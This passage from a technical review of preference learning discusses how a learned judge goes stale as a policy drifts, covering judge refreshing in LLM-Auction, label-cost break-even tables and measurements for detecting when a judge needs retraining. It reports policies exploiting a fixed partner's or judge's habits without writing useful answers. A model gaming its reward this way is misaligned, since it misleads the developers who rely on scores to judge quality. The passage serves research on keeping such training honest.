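| All pairs from the trained policies | 19 |
| Flagged pairs from the trained policies | 30 |

The 44 is an estimate: 4.4% divided by the 10% of reference pairs that were flagged. Some of these errors are on near ties, where a mistake hardly matters. If we count only pairs where the true preference was at least 80% one way, flagged pairs contained about 26 errors per 100 for the reference policies and 22 for the trained ones. With a limited labelling budget, it may therefore be better to generate many ordinary pairs and label those with the most disagreement, much as Asghari and colleagues did. The game could still be worthwhile if the judge learns more from the game's errors than from ordinary ones.

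Nobody has tested this. Formenti and colleagues collected no human labels and used a language model in place of people throughout. They also didn't retrain the ensemble on the errors they found, and they say that any gain in its robustness "remains to be established".

The policies did improve. According to the same language model, the leader's answers beat those of a policy trained by a Nash method 54.9% of the time, even though the leader had only learned to avoid disagreement. Freezing the leader while the follower trained made the follower worse at obeying explicit instructions. The researchers suggest that a follower can exploit a fixed partner's habits without learning to write useful answers.

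### Refreshing the judge at intervals

The most direct correction is to collect labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the judge. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this on a fixed schedule for a language model that works advertisements into its answers. The judge predicts how likely a user is to click on each advertisement. An answer's reward is the sum of each advertisement's click probability times its advertiser's bid, minus a penalty for too many advertisements or bad formatting.

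Each round has two phases:

1. Freeze the language model, collect users' clicks on its answers, and retrain the click predictor on them.
2. Freeze the predictor, have it score five answers to each query, and train the language model on the best and worst of them with DPO.

Revenue per query was 60% higher than with the best earlier method, and both revenue and the predictor's accuracy rose from round to round. But another language model simulated the users, and the main comparison doesn't include a predictor that is never retrained, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from retraining. Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which 1,000 new labels worked better than 1,000 old ones, is better evidence that retraining on new labels helps.

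Halving the number of feedback samples reduced revenue by 24%. When the simulated user's own clicks replaced the predictor, revenue was 31% higher than with the full method, so even a regularly refreshed predictor was far from perfect.

Zhao and colleagues sampled ten answers per query for each refresh, or about 120,000 answers for their 12,000 training queries. At \$0.50 each, human judgments of these answers would cost \$60,000 per refresh. Clicks are almost free for a company that already has users, but they show what caught a user's attention, which may differ from what the user would prefer on reflection. Collecting clicks also requires showing users answers from a policy whose judge is already outdated.

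### The break-even point

Suppose a game starts with $S$ seed labels, including those used to train its judge, and refreshes the judge $K$ times with $m$ labels each. Iterative preference learning runs for $T$ rounds with $n$ labels each. If both reach the same quality, the game saves labels when:

$$S + K m < T n$$

With 20,000 seed labels and two refreshes of 10,000, the game uses 40,000 labels. Five rounds of iterative learning with 20,000 labels each use 100,000. The game therefore saves 60,000 labels, or \$30,000 at \$0.50 each. At the Skywork team's pace, labelling would take 13–20 weeks instead of 33–50. These numbers are illustrative, and no experiment has shown that the two methods would reach equal quality. If the game's policy were only as good as the iterative one after two rounds, the game would save no labels, because those two rounds also use 40,000.

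The saving also disappears if the game needs eight refreshes instead of two, or if iterative learning becomes more efficient.

| Assumption | Iterative learning | Game | Labels saved by the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 100,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Iterative learning needs 40% of its labels | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Iterative learning needs a tenth of its labels | 10,000 | 40,000 | −30,000 |
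| Both need a tenth of their labels | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |

Asghari and colleagues measured a tenfold reduction with simulated labels. If it holds for human labels, iterative learning would need only half as many labels as the game needs for its seed, so no refresh schedule could make the game cheaper. The last row assumes the same techniques work equally well for the game. The game would then still save 60% of the labels, but that would be worth only \$3,000.

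### Deciding when a refresh is due

LLM-Auction refreshes its judge every round. A developer who wants to refresh it less often has to detect when the judge has become unreliable, and there is no established threshold for this. Three measurements can help.

Measuring the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that produced the labelled answers requires no new labels, but it doesn't show whether the changes matter. A style that grows from 1% to 50% of answers may add only about 1.6 to the divergence, whereas scores in Wolf and colleagues' experiment collapsed at about 200. A developer could also train a classifier to distinguish the labelled answers from current ones, then read the answers it classifies with the highest confidence.

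**Win rate against older checkpoints.** A policy that beats its predecessor but loses to an older checkpoint may be cycling, in which case new labels might not help. If the training judge picks the winners, the win rate won't reveal the judge's errors, so people should judge at least some of the comparisons.

A policy's score against an old partner can fall without the policy getting worse. During IB-RL training, the salesperson's success with a fixed simulated customer rose and then fell, yet the final policy did best with the unfamiliar customer. Success with the current partner can also be misleading. In a negotiation task, two agents that Wang and colleagues trained together reached agreement with each other 97% of the time, but each reached agreement with a copy of itself only about 71% of the time. Testing against partners from outside the training run is more reliable.

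The most direct test is **fresh human agreement with the judge**. People label a random sample of pairs from the current policy, and the developer compares their agreement with the judge to its level on the original test pairs. Noise in the labels makes small declines hard to detect. In the bulleted-list example, the judge's error rose from 5.5% to 8.4% and then to 23.8%. If people mislabel a random fifth of pairs, their disagreement with the judge rises from 23% to 25% and then to 34%. A sample of 500 labels has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the developer would detect the rise to 34% but usually miss the rise to 25%. Detecting the smaller rise even half the time would take about 2,300 labels.

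Agreement can also fall because the policy's answers have become more alike and so harder for anyone to rank. In that case people would agree less with each other too, so having a second person label some of the pairs helps to separate the two causes. Checking 500 pairs after each of five rounds adds 2,500 labels to the game's 40,000, not counting the second labels.
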